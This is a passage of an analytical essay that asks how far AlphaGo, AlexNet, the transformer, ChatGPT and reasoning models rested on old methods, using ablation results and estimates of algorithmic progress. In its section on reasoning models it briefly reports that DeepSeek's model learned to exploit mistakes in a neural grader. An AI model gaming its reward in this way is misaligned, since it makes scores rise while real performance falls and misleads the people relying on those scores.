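Müller calls AlphaGo's search and simulated games "normal", and its self-play training and value network "new". He says that before AlphaGo, specialists thought judging Go positions from learned knowledge was hopeless. As recently as 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended skipping such judgments entirely.

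However, the idea of a value network was old. In the 1990s, a neural network that had learned to judge positions by playing itself reached superhuman strength at backgammon. Maddison and colleagues describe a 1994 Go network that learned from self-play to predict which player would end up with each part of the board, though it beat only a simple hand-coded program.

The value network seems best labelled "adapted", because its design, its training by self-play and its role in the search all had working predecessors. But someone who credits breakthroughs to new techniques could reply that no usable value network existed for full-size Go before AlphaGo, and that training on only one position per game was a real discovery about how to build one.

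### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and measured the effect in Elo, a rating system in which only the difference between two players matters. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%. (The formula printed in the paper has *e* in place of 10, but its example of a 79% chance for a lead of 230 points fits only with 10.)

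The table shows the ratings on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs. The last two columns show the formula's results for those ratings. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo | Full version's chance of beating it | Its chance of beating Fan Hui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 2,890 | – | 47% |
| No value network | 2,416 | 94% | 6% |
| No simulated games | 2,177 | 98% | 1.5% |
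| No policy network | 2,077 | 99% | 0.8% |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Search with simulated games only | 1,457 | over 99.9% | 0.02% |

The formula fits the results well. The full version actually won 95% of its games against the version without a value network and 99% against the one without simulated games. The figures for Fan Hui are rougher because he played only ten games, all against a larger version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines. That version's rating of 3,140 implies a 79% chance of beating him in each game. It won all five formal games and three of the five faster, informal ones.

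The full AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone (1,929), the best of the other programs in the tournament. Removing the value network takes away 474 of those points, about half. Without that network, the most disputed part of the system, AlphaGo would still have beaten every earlier program easily but would have had little chance against a professional.

Together, the policy and value networks raised AlphaGo's rating by slightly less than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with the version that used only simulated games, adding the policy network gained 959 points, adding the value network gained 620, and adding both gained 1,433. But the chance of beating Fan Hui, a professional, rose by far more than the sum, from almost nothing to 6% with the policy network, 0.8% with the value network, and 47% with both. Most of this apparent synergy comes from a threshold, since AlphaGo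 had little chance of beating a professional until its strength approached professional level.

### The dispute about novelty

The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". He credited established methods, superb software engineering and fairly standard hardware. Karpathy also considered the methods mostly standard.

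Irpan called the result "very impressive, but not surprising", because the 2014 paper had made the next step obvious. The self-play training did surprise him, since he had assumed that all the improvement came from search. He thought connecting the network to the search mattered less.

The component results do not support that last point. Without search, the policy network trained on human games was rated 1,517. The self-play copy won more than 80% of its games against that network. By the rating formula, this puts the copy at least 240 points higher, but it could still be below Crazy Stone. Search took AlphaGo far beyond earlier programs.

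Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's jump in strength came from resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors without GPUs, while the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Brundage thought AlphaGo with a single GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than Zen's newest version.

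The hardware tests by Silver and colleagues partly support him. AlphaGo was rated 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two, 2,890 with eight, and 3,168 on a cluster with 280. The one-GPU version was 252 points above Crazy Stone, which implies an 81% chance of winning, even though it had two seconds per move and Crazy Stone had five. Scientific American reported that the large cluster improved performance only marginally, which fairly describes the gains beyond eight GPUs but not those from the first few.

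Brundage also wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all earlier programs even without tree search, but the component table contradicts this. The version that outperformed them did not use the simulated games but still used tree search.

He argues more broadly that nobody had measured the trend properly. If a project spends far more than its predecessors, a forecaster should expect a result above the trend set by small teams with cheap machines. This is a version of the delay described earlier.

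Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that AI abilities could rise very quickly, saw a sharp break in the progress of computer Go. His main evidence, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, is that within about two years the field went from having no program close to beating a professional to having programs so strong that DeepMind stopped bothering with human opponents. He wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, with fast progress only in the last part of that period.

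Michael Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo mattered because it learned something like a strong player's intuition from examples, not because Go is difficult or the win came early. Neural networks were starting to do the same for images, sound and language, so he saw AlphaGo as part of a broader advance and "not as a revolutionary breakthrough in itself". By contrast, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scored positions with more than 8,000 factors taken from detailed chess knowledge, and its technology turned out to be useful for little else. Nielsen also warned that success with one kind of intuition does not guarantee success with others.

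Most of these claims are compatible because they are about different things. Irpan wrote about where the methods came from, and Yudkowsky wrote about how fast performance rose. A system built from known methods can still produce a sharp jump in performance. Nielsen wrote about what the same methods could do elsewhere, which doesn't depend on their origin or on how fast performance rose.

Scientific American and Müller contradict each other on the value network. Müller makes the stronger case, that something important had changed, even if the idea was old. Brundage and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of AlphaGo's jump in strength would remain after a fair adjustment for resources. The one-GPU result suggests that AlphaGo would still have had a substantial lead over Crazy Stone, but would not have been strong enough to beat a professional in 2015.

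### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo kept improving. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Brundage estimated Lee's rating at around 3,500 points, so the version that had played Fan Hui five months earlier would have had about an 11% chance of winning each game against Lee. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none.

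AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 with a simpler design. It started from random play and learned without human games, using only the rules and the positions of the stones. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer used simulated games played to the end. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), this took only three days of training. Grace notes that the program also won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

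The biggest change from the 2016 AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero was in the training. In 2016 the value network learned from games played by a policy network that did not look ahead, so the moves and results were of amateur quality. AlphaGo Zero searched before every move of its training games, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the winner. A better network strengthens the search, which then provides better examples for the network. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) describes the core idea as simple: a program can keep improving if it can turn computing time into better judgments and then learn from them.

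Later in 2017 DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi under the name AlphaZero, and beat the leading program in each. This settled a doubt John Langford had raised in 2016 in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*. Tree search with random simulated games was known to work unusually well in Go, and he was unsure whether AlphaGo's approach would extend to games where such search worked less well. AlphaZero did not use random simulated games.

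Search remained essential. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, found that doubling the search per move still added about 200 Elo points to the finished program, enough to win 76% of games against the version with half the search.

Removing the simulated games from the 2016 design lowered its rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did, but AlphaGo Zero played without them and was much stronger. A better design may not need a part that an earlier one depended on. The human games and the simulated games were useful while the value network was weak, and became unnecessary once it was good.

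The recombination account therefore explains the 2016 program better than it explains the program's successors. AlphaGo's core, deep networks guiding a tree search, came from work that was public in 2014, and every later version kept it. The later versions improved partly by discarding components, which also fits Sutton's argument that built-in human knowledge eventually holds a system back. They improved too because of a training loop that had no established counterpart in the Go programs of 2014, although it used familiar ingredients, including network designs from image recognition.

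## What was old and what was new in AlexNet, the transformer, ChatGPT and reasoning models

AlphaGo played a single game with exact rules. AlexNet, the transformer, ChatGPT and reasoning models led more directly to the AI systems people use today, and they too consist largely of parts that specialists already knew. They differ in how large a jump each one made and how well anyone has measured what each part contributed.

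### AlexNet: a 1980s design with enough data and computing power

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into about 1,000 categories. They were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the next-best entry had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had 60 million parameters.

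AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image, so a detector for a vertical edge works anywhere in the picture. This takes far fewer parameters than learning separate detectors for each location. AlexNet was trained with backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change.

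| Part | Earlier history | In AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Popular from the 1980s | Unchanged |
| Convolutional network | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | Much larger, with eight layers |
| Training on GPUs | 4 times faster than an ordinary processor in 2006, 60 times by 2011 | New code that split the network between two GPUs |
| ImageNet | Annual contest from 2010 | 1.2 million labelled photographs for training |
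| Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input | 2010 | Used throughout |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Introduced in 2012 by the same laboratory | Used in two layers |

Hinton and his colleagues popularised backpropagation but did not discover it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

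AlexNet's main combination, convolutional networks trained on GPUs, also existed before 2012. Dan Ciresan's group used it to win four image contests between May 2011 and September 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues call Ciresan's design "somewhat similar" to their own, but they built a larger network and trained it on far more images.

A 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports how much some individual parts of AlexNet lowered its top-5 error. Using two GPUs, which allowed twice as many pattern detectors in each convolutional layer, lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. A step that damps a detector when its neighbours respond strongly also lowered it by 1.2 points, and a change in how the network summarises neighbouring outputs lowered it by 0.3. These gains total 2.7 points, about a quarter of AlexNet's 10.9-point lead, though they were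 measured one at a time and their combined effect may differ from this total.

Other parts mattered because they made such a large network possible. ReLUs made training several times faster, and the team could not have experimented with networks of this size without them. Training on cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs kept the network from memorising its examples. Dropout also reduced memorisation, but it roughly doubled the number of training steps.

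Dropout is the best candidate for a new technique in AlexNet. The 2012 abstract calls it "a new regularization method", and the reprint calls it "recently developed". Researchers soon relied on it less in image networks, after they found other ways to stabilise training. Like the simulated games in AlphaGo, dropout was important to the first successful design but less so to later ones.

In the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the networks of the 1980s had disappointed because they needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation". AlexNet therefore fits the missing-part route to a jump. It came soon after the parts it needed, since the contest began in 2010 and the much faster GPU networks appeared in 2011. AlexNet also supports the scale position, but only in part. Every contestant had the same photographs, and AlexNet trained for five to six days on two video-game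 graphics cards that other groups could have bought.

### Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network

In March 2022 Karpathy tested how much later methods alone could have improved a neural network from 1989. He rebuilt LeCun's digit-reading network, which had only 9,760 parameters, and added the methods one after another while keeping the number of training images at 7,291. The original images no longer exist, so he shrank images from a later collection to replace them. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the exercise into course notebooks.

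| Version | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun's published result | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 4.09% |
| Plus a modern way to score errors in training | 4.38% |
| Plus a modern rule for adjusting parameters | 3.59% |
| Plus copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and ReLUs | 1.59% |
| Reconstruction with 50,000 images and no new methods | 2.74% |
| All the new methods and 50,000 images | 1.25% |

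The new methods removed about 60% of the errors. More than half of that gain came from the shifted copies, which imitate having more data. Even this experiment did not hold compute fixed, because the improved network needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 computer instead of three.

Training on about seven times as many images (Karpathy mistakenly recalled ten times in 2025) removed a third of the errors without any new method. Together, the two improvements reduced errors by less than the sum of their separate reductions, probably because both mainly stop the network from memorising its training examples.

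After that, Karpathy ran out of ideas that helped. A miniature transformer for images did worse than the convolutional network at the same size, and many other inventions since 1989 help only in much larger networks. He concluded that if he had been working in 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the 1989 network and 165 times as many training images.

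The rerun probably overstates what methods could have done in 1989, because Karpathy knew which ones had worked. A researcher at the time would have had to find them among many that did not. The rerun also shows why methods and scale are hard to separate, because nobody could have discovered the value of some techniques on a network that small.

### The transformer: what happened when a part was removed

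In 2016 the leading translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each update depends on the previous one, so a GPU cannot process all the words at once. Researchers had begun adding attention in 2014, which lets the system use any word of the original sentence directly as it translates.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their design, the transformer, each word draws information from the others in four steps:

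1. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the word's query with every key by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.
3. It scales these scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1.
4. It uses the weights to average the values, which gives a new description of the word in its context.

In symbols, with *d* as the length of each key:

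Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

In one example from the paper, the word "making" draws heavily on the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. A recurrent layer needs 50 steps in sequence for a 50-word sentence, whereas the transformer handles all 50 words at once. The transformer also needs less arithmetic if the sentence has fewer words than the network uses numbers to describe each word (512 in this case).

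| Part | Earlier work | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One network to read, another to write | 2014 | Kept |
| Attention | 2014 | Kept, with a new scaling factor |
| Self-attention, between words of the same text | 2016 | Became the main operation |
| Translation without recurrence | ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017), which used convolutions | Attention instead of convolutions |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | 2015 | Kept |
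| Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range | 2016 | Kept |
| Multi-head attention, which runs several attention operations side by side | None | New |

BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. From English to German, the transformer scored 28.4. The best earlier single model had scored 26.0, and the best ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, had scored 26.4. Single-model scores in the paper's comparison had risen from 24.6 in 2016 to 26.0 in 2017, so the transformer's 2.4-point lead over the best single model equaled less than two years of progress at that rate. From English to French, it beat the best ensemble by only half a point.

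The savings in training compute were more striking. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 in German with about one twenty-third of the compute used to train the best ensemble, although in French it scored below every rival in the comparison. Vaswani and colleagues compared their system with other groups' systems, which differed in many ways besides recurrence, so they could not say how much removing recurrence had contributed. Only later experiments measured the transformer's efficiency gain under controlled conditions.

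#### Was removing recurrence a new technique?

The transformer's removal of recurrence was arguably a new technique. Vaswani and colleagues knew of no earlier system of its kind that relied entirely on self-attention, and *Transformadores* (2023), a Spanish introduction to the subject, calls the removal of recurrence the most important milestone for networks based on attention. Without recurrence the network has no information about word order, so the team also had to add a code for each word's position.

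The transformer can be seen as a recombination of existing methods. ByteNet and ConvS2S had already translated without recurrence, and a 2016 system had used attention without recurrence for a different language task. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls it "a natural line of investigation" to see whether a model could rely mainly on attention. The survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) lists the transformer under attention methods as "Parallelized Attention".

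The component tests also support recombination as the explanation. Replacing multi-head attention with a single attention operation lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU points, and replacing the position codes with an older kind made almost no difference. If the 0.9-point loss carried over to the main German test, the smaller transformer would score about 26.4 without multi-head attention, its most original part. It would still match the best earlier ensemble while using a small fraction of the compute.

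The transformer therefore seems closer to recombination than to a new technique, though less clearly than AlexNet. Arthur's test is whether a technology uses a new base principle. This test could support the other answer, because passing information directly between words is a different principle from carrying it along in a summary. But attention had introduced that principle by 2014, as an addition to recurrent networks. The discovery in 2017 was that the older principle could be dropped.

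None of the three routes to a jump explains the 2017 result well. The transformer's parts were recent, so they could not have been combined much earlier, and it improved performance only moderately. Its larger effects came later, when laboratories used its efficiency to train on much more text.

### ChatGPT: known methods in a form that anyone could use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It combined a language model from the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 (2020), with a chat window and training on human feedback. In this training, the model first learns to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the second network.

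OpenAI had used this full sequence for InstructGPT earlier in 2022. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of human preferences in reinforcement learning back to 2017. Of the four systems, ChatGPT is the clearest case of recombination, judged by whether every part had already worked on a real task.

ChatGPT is the hardest of the four to assess as a breakthrough. OpenAI did not publish tests of its components, and the jump people remember was in the number of users rather than in a benchmark score.

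A test by Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of what preference training can do. They compared their model R1 before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which included rewards for preferred answers. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model judges which answer is better, rose from 62 to 88. Its score rose only from 78% to 80% on a mathematics contest and hardly changed on a broad test of knowledge.

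The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, because DeepSeek's preference labels came from a language model and the same stage included other training. Still, DeepSeek's result suggests that preference training can make a capable model much more pleasant to use while adding little to what it can do. If that was also true in 2022, ChatGPT fits the threshold route. The model's abilities had been improving for years, and it became useful to most people once it reliably answered their questions.

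### Reasoning models: an old method with a better starting point

OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and described the training in detail. Again, most of the methods already existed. The general type of reinforcement learning used dates from 1992. In 2022, researchers showed that language models do better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, and others trained models on solutions the models had written themselves, keeping only those with correct final answers.

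DeepSeek first trained a version named R1-Zero, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The training repeated these steps:

1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. It writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. A simple program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. A separate reward covers the required format.
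4. A formula compares each reward *r* with those of the other answers to the same question: advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
5. The computer adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits that prevent large changes.

Leaving aside the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

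#### What the training achieved

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of this style during reinforcement learning, although the base model's training data included plenty of mathematical reasoning from the web.

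The starting score of 15.6% makes the jump look bigger than it was, because base models are poor at following instructions. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The model given the new training scored roughly twice that. After several further stages, the finished R1 reached 79.8%, about the same as o1.

Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Guo and colleagues put its cost at $202,000 and the cost of the whole R1 project at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures exclude training the base model, which had 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

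Part of the jump may be a threshold effect. Each AIME answer is a single number, and one mistake usually makes it wrong. If a typical problem took ten independent steps, accuracy would rise from 15.6% to 77.9% when the success rate per step rose from 83% to 97.5%. Real problems don't divide so neatly, but checking its work should help a model most on long solutions. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

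#### Why it had not worked earlier

The method depends on the model solving some problems by itself. If it answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^16

If a model has probability *p* of answering a problem correctly, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is 93% when *p* is 15.6%, 15% when *p* is 1%, and 1.6% when *p* is 0.1%. A weak model therefore rarely produces anything to reward. The web-browsing agent that Karpathy worked on at OpenAI had the same problem.

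DeepSeek's early experiments fit this explanation. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Factors other than size also mattered. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics, and it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventional version. That model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned the method from o1's solutions. This check was useful because DeepSeek had trained its own base model on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI models.

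A reliable checker was just as necessary. When DeepSeek used a neural network to score answers for helpfulness as the reward, the score kept rising while performance in programming contests fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. For mathematics, DeepSeek used only problems whose answers a program could check, and left out proofs.

The newest part of DeepSeek's training method, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published in 2024, seems to have been replaceable. On a smaller model, a standard algorithm from 2017 did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. The newer algorithm's main advantage was needing less memory and computation.

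Reasoning models are therefore a good example of the missing-part route. Reinforcement learning was ready long before language models were good enough to benefit from it, and companies built those models for other purposes. Supporters of the scale position can reply that scaling made the models good enough. Once the combination worked, progress seems to have become more regular, as in the steady gains Amodei described.

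### Did each breakthrough come from new data?

The AI researcher Jack Morris offers a different explanation for these four cases. In 2025 he argued, in an essay reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, that the basic methods all existed by the 1990s and that each breakthrough came from learning from a new source of data on a large scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
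| AlexNet | ImageNet |
| The transformer and the first large language models | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback | People's judgments of answers |
| Reasoning models | Programs that check answers |

Morris thinks that other designs could have taken the place of AlexNet or the transformer. His main evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of language model in hundreds of ways, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, similarly found in his own work that with enough parameters and training time, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point".

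AlexNet is evidence against the strong form of this argument. The other entrants in 2012 had the same ImageNet photographs, and their best result was 10.9 percentage points worse than AlexNet's. ImageNet made the jump possible, but it does not explain why only AlexNet made it.

New data explains the transformer even less well. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on standard collections of translated sentences that earlier systems had used. Large-scale training on web text came later, partly because the transformer reduced the computation such training required.

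Human feedback fits Morris's pattern better. He dates the method to 2022, but the first work on human preferences came five years before ChatGPT. That gap supports his argument, because it suggests that having the method was not enough.

For reasoning models, the answer depends on what counts as data. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics problems from existing exams and contests, a tiny amount compared with the text that trained the base model, and the model wrote the solutions itself. If an answer-checking program counts as a source of data, then so do the rules of Go, which allowed AlphaGo Zero to learn from its own games. Almost any successful training method would confirm the thesis under such a broad definition.

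Karpathy's rerun is evidence against the idea that the dataset largely determines the result. With the same number of images, better methods removed 60% of the errors, while using seven times as many images removed a third. Betker's observation is consistent with this because it applies to models with enough parameters and training time. Computing power is always limited, so a method that gets more from each operation can determine what is achievable.

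A weaker version of Morris's argument, that the missing part is often a source of data or feedback, holds up well. Morris expected the next breakthrough to come from such a source too, perhaps video or robots.

### Failed combinations are easy to forget

All these histories start from a success and leave out the failed combinations of the same parts. DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful attempts is a welcome exception. In one attempt, inspired by AlphaGo, the team tried to combine a language model with tree search and a value network. They had the model divide answers into steps, searched for good sequences of steps, and trained both networks on the results. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, and when the team limited the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value network to judge unfinished answers, so the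 system did not keep improving as AlphaGo had.

In 2016 it would have been reasonable to predict that AlphaGo's approach would work for language. DeepSeek tried it and failed, but if it had succeeded, historians could now describe the result as an obvious recombination. The team also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning. They gave up because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model could easily exploit another model trained to judge the steps. Guo and colleagues say these failures do not prove the approaches cannot work, and they may be right, since their own successful method had failed on their first, smaller models.

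Ignoring failures can distort the comparison between recombination and new techniques. Suppose 100 teams combine known methods and 5 succeed, while 10 teams try new techniques and 1 succeeds. Five of the six successes are then recombinations, even though new techniques succeeded twice as often. The four cases here are all successes, so they show that combining known parts can produce very large advances, but not how often it does.

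## How much of measured progress came from new techniques

The histories of AlphaGo, AlexNet and the transformer show where particular methods came from, but not how much new methods as a whole have contributed compared with larger training runs. Researchers have tried to measure this for language models, mainly for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### Compute-equivalent gain

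Researchers usually measure progress from a new technique by how much training compute it saves. Suppose an old method uses compute *C*, and a new method reaches the same performance with *C* / *f*(*C*). Then *f*(*C*) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^17, the gain is 4. The gain is a function of *C* because a method may save more at one scale than at another.

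Performance here usually means loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probability to the actual next words. If two methods do not affect each other, their gains multiply, so a twofold gain and a threefold gain combine to make a sixfold gain.

The unit misses some important work, such as a method that keeps a very large training run from breaking down but may save few operations in a small one. It also doesn't separate new techniques from recombinations of existing ones, so judging novelty still requires looking at the history of each method.

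### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia text or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run:

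*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as enlarging *N* and *D* by fixed percentages every year, and looked for the percentages that best fit the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

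Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, or 14.4 doublings at one every seven and a half months. Uncertainty in the rate also compounds, so over nine years a halving time of 14 months would give a gain of about 210-fold, and one of 5 months would give about 3 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

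Even with this large figure, they attributed only 5–40% of the improvement in performance to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found a more basic problem, which is that the fit treats all developers in a given year as equally good. In fact, developers differ, and they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. The fit can then attribute a method's effect to data, or the reverse. In experiments that hold the method fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Since they divide by β to get the rate of progress, their rate could be nine times too high. At a ninth of that rate, compute needs would halve every six years, and the gain over nine years would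 be about threefold.

Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88% accuracy.

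### What happened when researchers removed the parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments instead of fitting a curve to published results. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
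|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main operation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for word position | The 2017 transformer's codes | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a rule for each unit's output | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
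| Newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

Every gain is less than twofold. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of recurrent network most language models used before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9.

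Nearly all of that shortfall comes from four parts of the transformer: the output rule, the normalisation, the position codes and the schedule. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency when all four are reverted, but the team measured a loss of only 1.33-fold when it reverted them together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may do worse than in the original Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

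Complementarity would produce this pattern. Suppose two parts do nothing separately but double efficiency together. Removing either one halves efficiency, so multiplying the two results predicts a gain of 4 when the real gain is 2. Ablations of a finished system, including those of AlphaGo and AlexNet, can therefore exaggerate what its parts contributed. The size of the effect here is uncertain, though. When the team compared individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the four parts together gave a gain of 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

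The small experiments left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. The team took further estimates from other studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### How two changes make up 88% of the gain

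Gundlach and colleagues then checked whether the gains grew with scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the size of the parameter adjustments separately for each design. They took 1.9 as the unavoidable loss and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

- LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 / *C*^0.067
- Modern transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 / *C*^0.093

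The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is the compute an LSTM needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a transformer needs to reach the same loss. This gain is proportional to *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute, so it becomes 1.9 times larger with every tenfold increase in *C*. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute.

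By contrast, the transformer with its four newer parts reverted had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, so those parts save roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues found one more scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, which became known as the Chinchilla rule after the team's model. The two rules perform almost equally at the scales Kaplan's team had studied, but the Chinchilla rule does better in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated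 this gain from the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn.

At the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the estimated total gain over the LSTM is 3,360. Because gains multiply, logarithms are needed to divide the total into shares that add up:

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
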